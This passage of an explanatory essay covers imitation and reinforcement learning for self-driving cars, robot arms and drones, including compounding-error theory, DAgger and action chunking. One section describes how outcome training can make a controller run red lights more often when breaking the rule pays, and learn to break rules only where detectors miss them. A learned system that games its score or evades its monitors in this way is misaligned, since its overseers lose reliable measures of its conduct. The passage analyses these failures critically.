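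*Efficient statistical validation* describes the rule's goal as ensuring that a car does not cause an accident, which is a narrower guarantee than never being in one. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) notes that there would be no collisions if every road user followed the rules. On real roads, a car that keeps its distance can still be hit from behind by one that does not.

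The rule's parameter values also depend on human judgement. Engineers must decide, for example, what counts as the minimum *reasonable* braking rate, b_min. If they assume that the rear car will brake at 8 m/s² instead of 4, the minimum gap falls from 40 metres to 13. If they keep 4 m/s² but allow a full second to react, the gap rises to about 57 metres. Engineers who set these values from recordings of ordinary drivers may build those drivers' habits into a rule that was meant to exclude them.

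The rule depends on accurate measurements, just as the governor does. If the sensors measure the front car's speed as 20 metres per second when it is really 15, the car behind will calculate correctly from the wrong speed and treat 40 metres as a safe gap when it needs about 51.

### Rules on top of a learned controller

Neither the governor nor the distance rule depends on how engineers built the controller underneath, so copying can be combined with written rules. A network trained on human drivers proposes an action, and a separate program checks it before the car carries it out. In the example above, the network proposes to hold its speed 20 metres behind the car in front. The check calculates a minimum of 40 metres, rejects the proposal and brakes until the gap is safe. This prevents the car from tailgating even though the network still has the habit.

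Such a check works best against misconduct that someone has already defined, such as speeding, following too closely or attacking a protected building. It does nothing about faults that no rule covers. It would not stop a cloned driver who passes a school at exactly the speed limit on an icy morning, or a cloned drone pilot who looks at a target for two seconds when a careful one would have looked for thirty. Arkin's governor can veto the pilot's shot only if the shot breaches a constraint, and it cannot make the pilot look for longer. His design does allow the robot to seek more evidence when its certainty is too low, but a robot that has copied a habit of being certain too soon would not do so.

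The network and the rule check can also work against each other. If most of the recorded drivers followed at 20 metres, the network's training data contains few examples at 40. Each time the check widens the gap, the network's proposals become less reliable, and it will probably try to close the gap again. The car could then repeatedly speed up and brake. Testers therefore need to measure how often the check intervenes and how many journeys the car completes, as well as how many violations remain, because a car can avoid violations by not driving.

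## The case for copying first and then training on outcomes

A middle view between copying operators and governing machines by written rules is that a controller should first learn the basics from demonstrations, then practice with a reward until it outperforms the people who taught it. Supporters accept that operators make mistakes, but they expect practice to remove the ones that lower the score. Yang and colleagues trained their drone controller this way.

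Copying first helps because trial and error works badly from scratch. A robot arm that moves at random will practically never make an espresso, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. A cloned controller succeeds some of the time, and training can then make the actions it took on those runs more likely.

### The penalty for leaving the human policy

In the first stage, engineers clone the operators. In the second, the controller acts, usually in a simulator, and training raises the probability of actions that led to better scores than expected. Many versions of the second stage also charge the controller for moving away from the cloned policy, so that it maximises

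expected reward − β × distance from the human policy

The usual measure of distance is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two policies give every action the same probability and grows as the policies move apart. The number β sets how strongly the penalty discourages departures from human behaviour. Engineers include the penalty because a simple reward leaves much of the desired behaviour unspecified. A car rewarded only for reaching its destination safely may learn to get there in reverse or on the wrong side of the road, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*.

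The penalty also determines which of the operators' faults survive. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π*0.6*, give the known solution to this trade-off:

new probability of an action ∝ human probability × exp(A / β)

Here A is the action's *advantage*, which is how much better we expect the run to go if the controller takes that action than if it follows its usual policy. Suppose drivers roll through a certain stop sign 80% of the time and stop the other 20%, and β is 0.5.

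- If stopping scores one point more than rolling, its weight rises from 0.2 to 0.2 × e² = 1.48, against 0.8 for rolling. The controller rolls through 35% of the time.
- If the score is the same either way, it still rolls through 80% of the time.
- If rolling scores one point more, because it saves time, it rolls through 97% of the time.

So training on outcomes makes a fault less common if it lowers the score, keeps it if it doesn't affect the score, and makes it more common if it raises the score. Lowering β to 0.25 would cut the 35% to 7%, but it would also make the controller more likely to lose any good habit that the score doesn't measure, such as giving cyclists extra room, because β applies equally to all the operators' habits.

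If operators never take an action, this formula gives it a probability of zero. The quantilizer does too, but it also caps how much more likely any action can become than it is among operators. The penalty sets no fixed cap, so a large enough reward can turn an action that operators rarely take into the usual one.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The best-known success of the two-stage method is AlphaGo, the program from Google's DeepMind that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. It first trained on a large library of games between human masters and then improved by playing against itself, as Discover's *The AI That Dominated Humans in Go Is Already Obsolete* recounts. The second stage made it stronger than the players it had learned from.

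A year later, DeepMind dropped the first stage. AlphaGo Zero began with the rules and random moves, and learned only from games against itself. After three days it beat the original AlphaGo 100 games to 0, according to Axios' *New AlphaGo AI learns without help from humans* (2017). Scientific American reported that DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and David Silver wrote that the new program was "no longer constrained by the limits of human knowledge".

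The two programs also differed in design, so the 100 games do not isolate the effect of the human data. In a cleaner test, DeepMind trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict the moves in human games. This network played better at first, but the self-taught program overtook it in playing strength within a day, even though the network trained on human games remained better at predicting professionals' moves.

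Go is unusually well suited to training on outcomes. Each game has a winner, so the rules provide a perfect measure of success. The software blocks illegal moves, so a program cannot win by making one. The simulated game is identical to the real one, and losing millions of games hurts nobody. A self-driving car has none of these advantages. It can arrive early by breaking the law, its simulator only approximates a street, and its failures on a real road can hurt people.

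### Waymo's experiment

*Imitation Is Not Enough* tested the combination of imitation and training on outcomes for driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), most of them at the robotaxi company Waymo, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, split into ten-second segments. A separate model, trained on human labels, estimated how likely each segment was to end in a collision or near miss if one of Waymo's planners drove it again. These estimates let the researchers train and test on the hardest scenes.

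They ran copying and practice together, alternating one imitation update with eight reinforcement learning updates. The training objective was

expected reward + λ × average log-probability of the human's recorded actions

The imitation term applies only to recorded situations. Where the car strays into something the humans never met, the reward has to guide it. That reward had two parts, both of which are zero at best:

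- The car loses points when it comes within a metre of another road user. At 0.4 metres, it loses 0.6.
- It also loses points when it comes within a metre of the road's edge or crosses it, up to a maximum of 2.

Lu and colleagues compared four controllers, counting a segment as a failure if the car hit something or left the road. MGAIL is a method of imitation that trains in a simulator, where the car experiences the results of its own actions, but without a reward for safety. These are the results after training on the hardest 10% of scenes:

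| Controller | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Distance covered compared with the human, all scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Imitation and reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest scenes, the combined controller failed 38% less often than the better of the two imitators. Across all scenes, MGAIL did slightly better, though the difference was within the variation between training runs. The combined controller also drove less far, which gave it fewer chances to hit something. Lu and colleagues found that a small reward for progress recovered much of the lost distance without making the car much less safe, while a large reward made its driving worse.

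The reward did not cover traffic law, so a car that ran a red light through an empty junction would score zero, the highest possible score. Lu and colleagues relied on imitation for the rules of the road, and they report that this led to some failures. They sorted 40 failures by the combined controller and 40 by MGAIL. The combined controller left the road in 2 cases and clipped something in 8, compared with 8 and 16 for MGAIL. But in 7 cases it strayed into another lane and caused a collision, and none of MGAIL's failures were of this kind. The cause could be that the reward covered keeping clear of other cars but not staying in lane, although 40 failures are too few to be sure. In another 15 cases, other vehicles hit the combined controller's car after it had departed from the recorded route, because they were replaying their own recorded movements and could not brake for it.

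Waymo has since moved further from human data. According to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025), the company used to rely heavily on manual driving, but its cars have now driven far more miles by themselves. It trains the driving model by reinforcement learning in simulation. A second model, the Critic, finds poor driving in the fleet's logs, and Waymo generates better alternatives and trains on them. A separate layer in the car checks each planned path. Waymo later added a simulator that can generate situations its fleet has never encountered (Waymo, 2026). The company reports fewer than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers, but that figure is for the whole system, and the contribution of reinforcement learning can't be separated out from it.

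NVIDIA, the chip company behind the self-steering car of 2016, has made a similar change. Its 2026 announcement, *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*, describes an open driving model with 32 billion parameters that the company refined by reinforcement learning. The announcement also introduces software for training such models in a simulator where every braking or steering decision affects what happens next.

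### A robot that practises in the real world

Amin and colleagues, at the robotics company Physical Intelligence, applied the idea to real robot arms that fold laundry, assemble boxes and make espresso. They started from a general model trained on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many robots, and fine-tuned it on demonstrations of the chosen task. They then repeated three steps:

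1. The robot attempts the task, and people judge whether each attempt succeeded. An operator watches some attempts and takes over to correct mistakes.
2. A second network, the value function, learns from all the data so far to predict how many steps remain until success. Each step costs one point, and a failed attempt costs a large number of extra points.
3. The researchers label every action in the data as better or worse than a threshold, using the value function, and retrain the robot's model with the labels as an additional input. When the robot works, they set that input to "positive".

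Suppose the value function predicts that the robot needs 1,000 more steps to finish the task, and 50 steps later it predicts 900. The robot has made 100 steps' worth of progress in 50, so those actions have an advantage of 50. The model can learn from both good and bad actions because the label distinguishes them.

This method stays near the recorded behaviour without a separate penalty term, because the model learns to reproduce the actions labelled as better in a mixture of human actions and the robot's own earlier ones. If 30% of the recorded folds leave a shirt's collar facing up, and 90% of those and 10% of the others are labelled positive, then asking the model for a positive action gives a collar-up fold 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.07) = 79% of the time.

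Practice on the robot more than doubled the number of successful espressos and mixed-laundry folds per hour, and roughly halved the failure rate on those tasks. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping. Success rates passed 90% on every task except mixed laundry, which was tested with a button-up shirt. On the easier task of folding T-shirts and shorts, two rounds of at most 300 attempts per robot raised output by 50% without human corrections.

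The most relevant test for inherited faults used a single T-shirt, laid out so that the robot trained by imitation often folded it wrongly. The researchers counted a fold as a success only if the collar was centred and facing up. After two rounds of 600 attempts, again without corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. Practice can therefore remove a specific bad habit quickly when the people scoring the attempts know about the habit and can see it.

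The method could pass on operators' faults in two ways. First, Amin and colleagues label every human correction as positive. They call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but they also say that even experts cannot keep the quality of their corrections consistent. If an operator takes over and then grips the cup too hard, that grip is labelled as good. Second, the robot explores little and finds new behaviour mainly through chance variation and human takeovers. If every demonstrator shares a habit and the robot never happens to do otherwise, the data contain no better action to label.

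The published comparisons are with earlier versions of the robot's controller and do not include the operators' speed and success rate. They show that practice improves on the cloned controller, but not whether the robot became better than its operators. Some of the improvement may have come from correcting ways in which the clone performed worse than the operators it copied.

### Driving without human examples

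If practice contributes so much, engineers might leave out human driving data, as DeepMind left out the games of Go masters. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple did this in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). Their simulator puts up to 150 cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians on a map, all controlled by copies of one network. A full training run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, and takes less than ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

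The network never trained on human driving, but it beat the best specialised systems on three standard driving benchmarks, two of which use recorded real-world scenes. On one benchmark, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the researchers judged only five to be both avoidable and its own fault. With every simulated road user set to drive safely, it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash, but the two figures are not comparable because the simulated cars received the positions of nearby traffic directly instead of recognising it with cameras, and they shared the road only with copies of themselves.

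Leaving out human drivers removes their faults from the training data, but engineers then have to specify good driving themselves. In one such system, the reward included terms for reaching goals, avoiding collisions, staying on the road and in lane, driving smoothly and stopping at red lights. The researchers varied the weights at random across simulated drivers, so some drove cautiously and others tended to run lights. Someone therefore has to decide how much weight to give a legal requirement such as stopping at a red light. Lowering that weight makes the same trained network more willing to run lights.

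Self-taught drivers may also develop habits that people do not expect. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that they may be unable to coordinate safely with humans, and uses a large model of human driving to keep them closer to normal behaviour. Cornelisse and colleagues asked how much human data this takes. They trained a clone on a small amount of driving by Waymo's expert drivers, then trained a new network by self-play with a KL penalty for departing from the clone. The network gained one point for reaching the goal and lost one for a collision or leaving the road.

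Trained with thirty minutes of human driving, the network caused a collision in 0.7% of scenes when tested among replayed human traffic, compared with 2.1% for self-play without the penalty and 1.6% for a leading imitation model trained on 52 days of driving. It also drove at a more human pace, averaging 64 time steps to finish a scene, against 38 without the penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues describe the faster cars as threading through narrow gaps where the others wait.

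The penalty restored patience that the reward did not require, but it would restore impatience just as readily if the 30 minutes came from impatient drivers. Cornelisse and colleagues measure the distance between policies in the opposite direction from the formula given earlier. Their penalty grows without limit as the network's probability of doing something the human model does approaches zero, so it strongly discourages dropping any human habit completely. However, a half-hour recording is short enough for a team to choose the driver carefully and check every minute.

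The network completed 97% of scenes safely, compared with 37% for the clone it was anchored to. Most of this gain made up for the clone's poor copying. When the researchers replayed the human drivers' movements in the simulator, none collided and fewer than 1% left the road. The replay favours the humans, since the surrounding traffic had originally reacted to them, but there is no sign that the network drove better than they did. Cornelisse and colleagues do not know exactly how the practice corrects the clone's mistakes, or whether the results would hold on real roads.

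### When breaking the rules pays

Training on outcomes corrects an operator's fault only if the score penalises it. If the score counts only task success, training can reinforce the fault, because breaking a rule sometimes helps complete the task. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found that the benchmarks they used score running a red light differently. CARLA penalises it nearly as heavily as hitting another vehicle, while nuPlan doesn't penalise it at all. Because nuPlan also penalises hard braking and strongly rewards progress, running the light can score better than stopping.

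A cloned controller breaks a rule about as often as the operators did, but outcome training can make the violation much more common. Suppose 1% of drivers run a particular red light, and doing so scores two points more than waiting. With β at 0.5, the formula for the penalised policy multiplies the weight on running the light by e⁴, or about 55. The controller then runs the light 36% of the time, despite the penalty for departing from the human policy.

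The same could happen with armed drones. If they are scored by targets destroyed, an unlawful attack that destroys its target scores as high as a lawful one, and higher than holding fire. Russia's archive of successful drone strikes would provide this kind of score if it were used for reinforcement learning, though public descriptions of the archive mention only recognition.

Engineers can penalise breaches as well as reward success, and this works for many traffic offences. A simulator has an exact record of the lights, the speed limit and the position of every car, so it can detect each violation. If it deducted ten points every time the controller ran the light in the example, the controller would almost never do it. A rule check on the finished controller could block any remaining violations.

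The reply is weaker where breaches are hard to detect. If the scoring system catches only one in ten, the ten-point penalty takes away one point on average, and running the light still scores one point more than waiting. The controller would run it about 7% of the time, seven times as often as the human drivers. Engineers could remove the advantage by raising the penalty above 20 points, but the controller would then also lose more points for each false alarm. If the system wrongly flags 5% of lawful crossings, the penalty must exceed 40 points to make waiting the better choice, and at that level each lawful crossing loses two points on average. The controller may then learn to avoid junctions with traffic lights.

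Training also favours breaches that the detector misses. If cameras catch red-light running at large junctions but not at small ones, a controller penalised for detected violations will learn to stop at the large ones. Its measured violations will fall while the undetected ones continue or increase, so the training score is a poor test of whether the penalty has worked.

Some of the most serious faults are hard to detect from recorded outcomes. A scoring system can record that a missile hit a vehicle, but may have no reliable way to establish who was inside. A simulator avoids this problem because it labels each simulated person as a civilian or a combatant, so it can penalise every unlawful attack. But its designers must also decide how civilians look and behave, and a controller trained there learns to spare only the kinds of civilians they included. After a real strike, the crew that carried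 it out may also label the outcome, and if they report dead civilians as combatants, the attack is rewarded in training.

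## Whether the learner's own errors build up

Cornelisse and colleagues started from a cloned driver that finished only 37% of its test scenes safely. Compounding error can make a clone fail this badly even when it predicts the human driver's actions well. A steering error changes what the car's camera sees next and can make the next decision harder, whereas misclassifying one X-ray doesn't make the next one harder to classify.

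### The quadratic bound

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. Give each step a cost between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible), so that a run of T steps costs at most T. Let ε be the average chance per step that the learner's action differs from the expert's, in the situations that the expert visits. The bound then follows in three steps:

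1. Until its first slip, the learner does what the expert would have done, so it meets the same situations and ε is the right error rate.
2. The chance of a slip somewhere in the run is therefore at most T × ε.
3. After a slip, the learner may be somewhere the expert never went. In the worst case, the slip costs all T steps.

Multiplying the chance of a slip by its worst cost gives

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + εT²

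With ε = 0.001 and T = 200 (40 seconds of flight at five decisions a second), the chance of a slip is at most 0.2 and the extra cost is at most 40 out of a possible 200. If each slip affected only its own step, the extra cost would be 200 × 0.001 = 0.2. Doubling the run to 400 steps quadruples the bound to 160, but only doubles the extra cost to 0.4 if slips don't affect later steps. At 1,000 steps the bound equals the maximum possible cost, so it no longer guarantees anything.

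The bound covers the case where all slips come at the start. If a slip is equally likely at every step and spoils everything after it, the expected loss over 200 steps is about 19. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites a task close to this, in which the learner predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. In training it always receives the correct previous item, but in use it receives its own last output. The paper's formula for this task gives about 18 mistakes in 200 steps, so mistakes do grow with the square of the horizon in some problems.

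Errors also tend to build up in clones that rely on their own previous action, like the fast drone that barely used its camera. *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) gives the example of such a clone driving toward a yellow light. If it wrongly keeps the accelerator pressed once, that mistake becomes part of its next input, and it will probably do so again.

Many slips do less damage than this. Bagnell (2015), in *An Invitation to Imitation*, suggests treating T as the number of steps one mistake can affect, rather than the full length of the run. If a car always returns to the middle of its lane within ten steps, each slip affects at most ten steps, and the extra cost over the 200 steps is at most 200 × 0.001 × 10 = 2.

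### DAgger

Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called *DAgger*, short for Dataset Aggregation. It collects the expert's answers in the situations that the learner gets itself into:

1. A person drives, and a network trains on the recording.
2. The network drives. At each step the person gives the steering they would have chosen, which the computer records but does not carry out.
3. The computer adds these answers to all the earlier data and retrains the network.
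4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat, and the engineers keep whichever version of the network performs best.

DAgger was tested on Super Tux Kart, a racing game, using a track that floats in space so that the kart can fall off. One lap gave about 1,000 training examples. A learner trained only to copy the human's laps fell off three or four times a lap, according to Bagnell, and more human laps didn't help, because they were all much alike and showed no recoveries. With DAgger, the kart stopped falling off after 15 rounds of training.

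In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program, the clone often got stuck against obstacles. The expert always jumped well before reaching them, so it had never shown how to get free. DAgger's learner also ran into obstacles, but the expert then showed it what to do in those positions. DAgger helped much less in handwriting recognition, where only the previous letter carries over from one prediction to the next, raising accuracy from 83.6% to 85.5%.

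The guarantee for DAgger is

learner's cost ≤ expert's cost + uTε + a constant

ε is the error rate in the situations that the learner itself reaches, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. Mistakes are *recoverable* when u is small. If the expert can always undo a mistake in five steps, u is 5, and the middle term in the earlier example is 1 instead of 40. If a wrong action sends the car over a cliff, u can be as high as 200, and the bound is 40 again. The theorem also requires a number of rounds that grows with u × T, which is about 1,000 when u is 5, though the game needed only 15.

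*Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2014) uses a cliff to illustrate another weakness of DAgger, that it counts every disagreement with the expert equally. Once a car has gone over the edge, the expert holds the wheel straight, which is very easy to predict. A learner that drives off the cliff immediately can therefore match the expert on nearly every step. Bagnell describes a version that avoids this by replacing the expert's preferred action with an estimate of how hard it would be for the expert to recover from each possible action.

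Bagnell also reports that DAgger trained a drone to fly through dense forest almost as well as a human pilot. In a common failure, the drone dodged a tree, lost sight of it, and then hit it sideways while avoiding the next one. The controller had no memory, so more corrections from the pilot would probably not have fixed this.

### Log-loss training

DAgger needs an expert who is available throughout training. Foster and colleagues found that, under certain conditions, plain behaviour cloning can avoid quadratic growth without such an expert if it uses the *logarithmic loss*, or log loss, as many engineers already do. For each recorded action, the log loss is log(1/p), where p is the probability that the network gave to that action. The loss is 0.11 when p is 0.9, 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.6 when p is 0.01.

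Adding logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities. The total log loss over a run therefore measures how likely the network was to produce the expert's whole sequence of actions, so training fits whole runs. The proof then uses two facts:

- The learner can lose out to the expert only on runs where they disagree at least once. The chance of a disagreement is the same whichever of them is in control, because they meet the same situations until the first one. The proof therefore needs no extra factor of T for the situations that the learner gets into afterwards.
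- With log-loss training, that chance depends on the number of recorded runs and on how many candidate policies the training has to choose from. It does not otherwise depend on T.

The result, which holds with probability 1 − δ, is

learner's extra cost ≤ 8R × log(2M/δ) / n

where R is the highest possible cost of a run, M is the number of candidate policies and n is the number of recorded runs. With a million candidates, 10,000 recordings and δ at 5%, the extra cost is at most 1.4% of R. That is 2.8 for a run of 200 steps and 5.6 for a run of 400, so doubling the horizon doubles the bound instead of quadrupling it.

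Foster and colleagues' result doesn't contradict Ross and Bagnell's. Ross and Bagnell hold the error rate per step fixed, so a longer run has more chances to go wrong. Foster and colleagues hold the number of recordings fixed and prove that a longer run need not be more likely to go wrong.

Foster and colleagues' result for log loss requires that the expert's policy be among the candidates, that the expert always do the same thing in the same situation, and that the learner share parameters across time steps instead of learning a separate policy for each one. They also prove that, without further assumptions, no interactive method such as DAgger can improve on this result. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the learner's shortfall relative to the expert did not grow with the length of the run when they kept the total reward on a fixed scale. However, the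 experts were trained programs, not people.

People do not meet the consistency condition. The same driver may brake early one day and late the next in what looks like the same situation. Foster and colleagues prove that, for inconsistent experts, the number of recordings needed to keep the learner's total error low can again grow with T², so runs twice as long can need four times as many recordings. This lower limit also applies to interactive methods. The number of recordings again grows linearly with T if mistakes are recoverable in a sense similar to DAgger's.

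The expert may not be among the candidates when the expert knows something the learner does not. A learner with only a camera cannot exactly copy a driver who pulls over because she hears a siren. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) studies learners that cannot represent the expert, and uses recorded data to give them a wider range of situations to practise from.

In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) tested a related case with simulated walking robots. The expert received the robot's exact state, while the learner normally received only the last three images. As the researchers added more random disturbance to the robot's movements, copying the expert did worse relative to training directly on a reward.

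### When actions are continuous

The bounds described so far treat an action as either matching the expert's or not. That suits a game controller with four buttons, but not a steering wheel. If the driver steered 0.3000 and the network steers 0.2999, the bounds count this harmless difference as an error. Nearly every step is then an error, so ε is close to 1 and the quadratic bound is about 40,000 for a run whose total loss can't exceed 200. A useful theory of steering has to account for how large each error is and whether it grows.

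Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that errors can grow exponentially with the horizon, even when the expert is consistent and reacts smoothly and the system is *stable*. Stable here means that the effects of a disturbance die away exponentially fast, whether the expert or nobody is in control. The proof covers a common kind of learner, which reacts smoothly to the current state alone and whose actions have the same randomness, if any, in every state. On some tasks, every learner of this kind makes errors in use that are exponentially larger than the best achievable error on the expert's recordings.

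A learner can make a stable system unstable, as a simplified example shows. A drone's sideways drift halves at each step if nobody touches the controls. The expert never drifts sideways, so the recordings contain no examples of correcting it. A network that fits the recordings perfectly could still have learned to push the drone further in the direction of any drift, adding 0.6 times the current drift at each step. Each step then multiplies the drift by 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, and a one-millimetre drift grows to nearly 14 metres after 100 steps.

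In this example, the learner could stay safe by never reacting to drift. Simchowitz and colleagues rule out this option with two systems that the learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The right policy for either system would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both, but it would not match what the expert did. If the system is already unstable, any method that learns only from recordings of the expert can fail because its errors grow exponentially.

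The four results rest on different assumptions:

| Result | How it measures errors | Main assumptions | Worst-case growth of extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross and Bagnell | Action matches or not | Fixed error rate in the expert's situations | T² |
| DAgger | Action matches or not | Expert answers in the learner's situations; mistakes are recoverable | T |
| Foster and colleagues | Action matches or not | Consistent expert among the candidates; parameters shared across steps | T |
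| Simchowitz and colleagues | Size of the error | Continuous actions; smooth learner; recordings stay close to the expert's usual path | Exponential |

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behaviour cloning keeps errors under control if the expert's recorded runs are spread widely enough around the usual path. In *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026) note that error growth drops back to about T² if each command is a target position and the machine simply moves there. The drone that Yang and colleagues trained on pilots' flights used target positions, so it is probably closer to this milder case than a drone that copies raw stick movements is.

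### Action chunking

Robot developers were already using *action chunking*, a method that can limit this growth. The network predicts the next several actions from one observation, and the robot carries out some or all of them before observing again. Nearly all leading robot controllers use this method, according to Lazzati and colleagues, but it slows reactions. At five decisions a second, a car that carries out five actions before observing again drives for a second without new information, covering 20 metres at 72 km/h.

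Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) proved in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that long enough chunks prevent drift from growing exponentially in systems that are stable with nobody in control. The network can't amplify its own drift during a chunk because it can't react to it, so the drift dies away. If the drone's network reacts to drift in only the first of every five steps, each chunk multiplies the drift by 1.1 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.07. Reacting at all five steps would multiply it by 1.6. Zhang and colleagues argue that many robot arms meet the stability condition because a separate low-level controller keeps moving the hand to the commanded position.

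Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, tested how often small errors die away. In each of twelve simulated robot-arm tasks, he added an error of typical size to a single action and measured how the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs changed over the next 24 steps. When the arm replayed recorded actions without feedback, the gap clearly shrank, by at least half, for at most 5.5% of starting points in any dataset. It clearly grew, at least doubling, for 3% to 31% of starting points, depending on the dataset. For the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain to classify.

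Giving the network a new observation at every step seldom shrank the gap either. But the gap did most of its growing in the first few steps and then levelled off. In these tasks, errors mostly persisted, rather than dying away as the guarantee for chunking requires or growing without limit as in the worst case.

### Pauses and memory

If stability is so rare, chunking must have other benefits. Lazzati and colleagues found that it can help a network imitate pauses in human demonstrations. When opening a drawer, the demonstrators reached the handle, paused for several steps, and then pulled. A network that receives only the current image has no information about how long it has been waiting, so at each step it waits or pulls with some probability, and may pull too early or too late. A chunk can avoid this by containing the whole pause.

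Across 90 simulated tasks with human demonstrations, chunking raised the success rate from 69% to 89%. But a network that chose a new action at every step, using an image from several steps earlier, reached 94%. It made as many decisions as the ordinary clone, so the benefit of chunking need not come from making fewer decisions. Lazzati and colleagues prove that older images can help because they were taken before the latest errors built up.

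Worst-case bounds on this error are a poor guide to actual failure rates. Over T steps, error can grow as 2^T for an ordinary clone, while the limit for a clone with a chunk or delay of k steps is about (k + 1)^(T/k). With T at 200 and k at 10, the growth factor falls from about 10^60 to about 10^21, which is still far too large to guarantee anything.

On some harder tasks, using a fixed older image was not enough to match chunking. When the robot had to hang up a tool, the ordinary clone succeeded 28% of the time, the network with an older image 52%, and chunking 75%. Picking the age of the image at random at each step raised success to 72%. Lazzati and colleagues conclude that a chunking network acts like a group of slightly different predictors whose mistakes partly cancel out.

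Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested how much human habits matter by changing the demonstrator. They trained networks that saw only the last two images on four simulated tasks. With human demonstrations, the networks did best when they carried out several actions between observations. With demonstrations from computer programs that reacted only to what they could currently observe, the networks did best at or near one action per observation. Adding artificial pauses and repeated alignment movements to one of these programs made it better again to carry out several actions between observations.

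Compounding error still mattered when data were scarce. In a furniture-assembly task with only 100 of the program's demonstrations, the learner did best when it took four actions between looks. Above 200 demonstrations, adding more made little difference to the best number of actions. Zhang and colleagues had found that chunking helped on the tool-hanging task even when the demonstrator had no hidden habits. Zeng and colleagues suspect this was because there was too little training data or because the demonstrator succeeded only about 70% of the time.

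With a longer memory of 16 or 20 past images and 200 human demonstrations of furniture assembly, the network did best when it received a new image after every one or two actions. This approach is more promising for vehicles than carrying out long chunks of actions between images, since a car that keeps track of how long it has been waiting can also keep checking the road. DAgger-style corrections fixed missed insertions but left the robot hovering and realigning, because the corrections contained the same hesitations as the demonstrations. So some failures that look like accumulated error occur because the network has copied a human habit without the memory that controlled its timing.

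### Noise injection

Chunking does not help in a system that is unstable when nobody is controlling it. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that changing the learning method alone cannot fix the problem in such a system, so the data have to change. With *noise injection*, a computer adds small random disturbances to the expert's actions during the recording. The expert has to respond to them, so the data include recoveries that a smooth run would never show.

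Zhang and colleagues prove that this can prevent errors from growing exponentially without going back to the expert after each round of training, as long as the expert's control is stable. In their tests on a simulated running robot, strong enough noise worked about as well as more complicated methods that repeatedly consult the expert. On a simulated humanoid, it was more reliable than DAgger, which can do poorly when its early networks perform badly and fill the data with unhelpful situations. Goyal also recommends training on disturbed states, because his networks rarely corrected an error when simply given another look.

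Noise can help even if it affects only the expert's training. Song and colleagues found that an expert program trained with extra motor noise could be better to copy than one trained for the exact test conditions. Their results suggest that the noise makes the expert react more smoothly, which makes its actions easier to predict.

Noise injection jerks the steering wheel at random, which is dangerous in traffic, so it suits simulators and test tracks better than public roads. The shifted camera images that Pomerleau and the NVIDIA team used had a similar effect without moving the car off its path. The corrections for those images came from a formula, whereas noise injection records how the operator recovers, including any tendency to react late or too hard.

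### What a perfect copy inherits

All these guarantees limit how much worse the learner does than the expert, so they cover the copying gap but not the operator gap. Foster and colleagues say explicitly that their expert is an arbitrary policy and "is not assumed to be optimal".

If each step spent following the car in front too closely carries a penalty of 1, a driver who does this in 50 of 200 steps has a total penalty of 50. With the earlier error rate of 0.001, the quadratic bound limits the clone's total penalty to 50 + 40 = 90. DAgger with u at 5 lowers that limit to 51, plus the constant. A learner that copied the driver perfectly would have a penalty of exactly 50. The theory does not require the learner to follow at a safer distance than the driver, and a learner that did so would count as making errors.

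Copying an operator more accurately can even make the operator's fault more consistent. If a driver tends to follow other cars too closely, a poor clone might sometimes leave more room by accident, but a perfect one would follow too closely as often as the driver did.

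## Whether operators' errors cancel out or are copied

A learned policy can perform better than the operator it imitates. If a driver's mistakes follow no pattern, a network trained on many hours of her driving cannot predict them from its inputs and may not reproduce them. Psychologists measured this effect in 1970, almost two decades before Pomerleau described ALVINN.

### Models that beat the people they copy

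Goldberg (1970), in *Man versus Model of Man*, studied 29 clinical psychologists who had each rated 861 psychiatric patients from least to most psychotic, based on the patients' personality-test results. Hospitals and clinics had diagnosed every patient as either psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula that predicted the ratings from a weighted sum of the test's 11 scores. He fitted it to the ratings alone, without using the diagnoses, so the method was effectively behaviour cloning.

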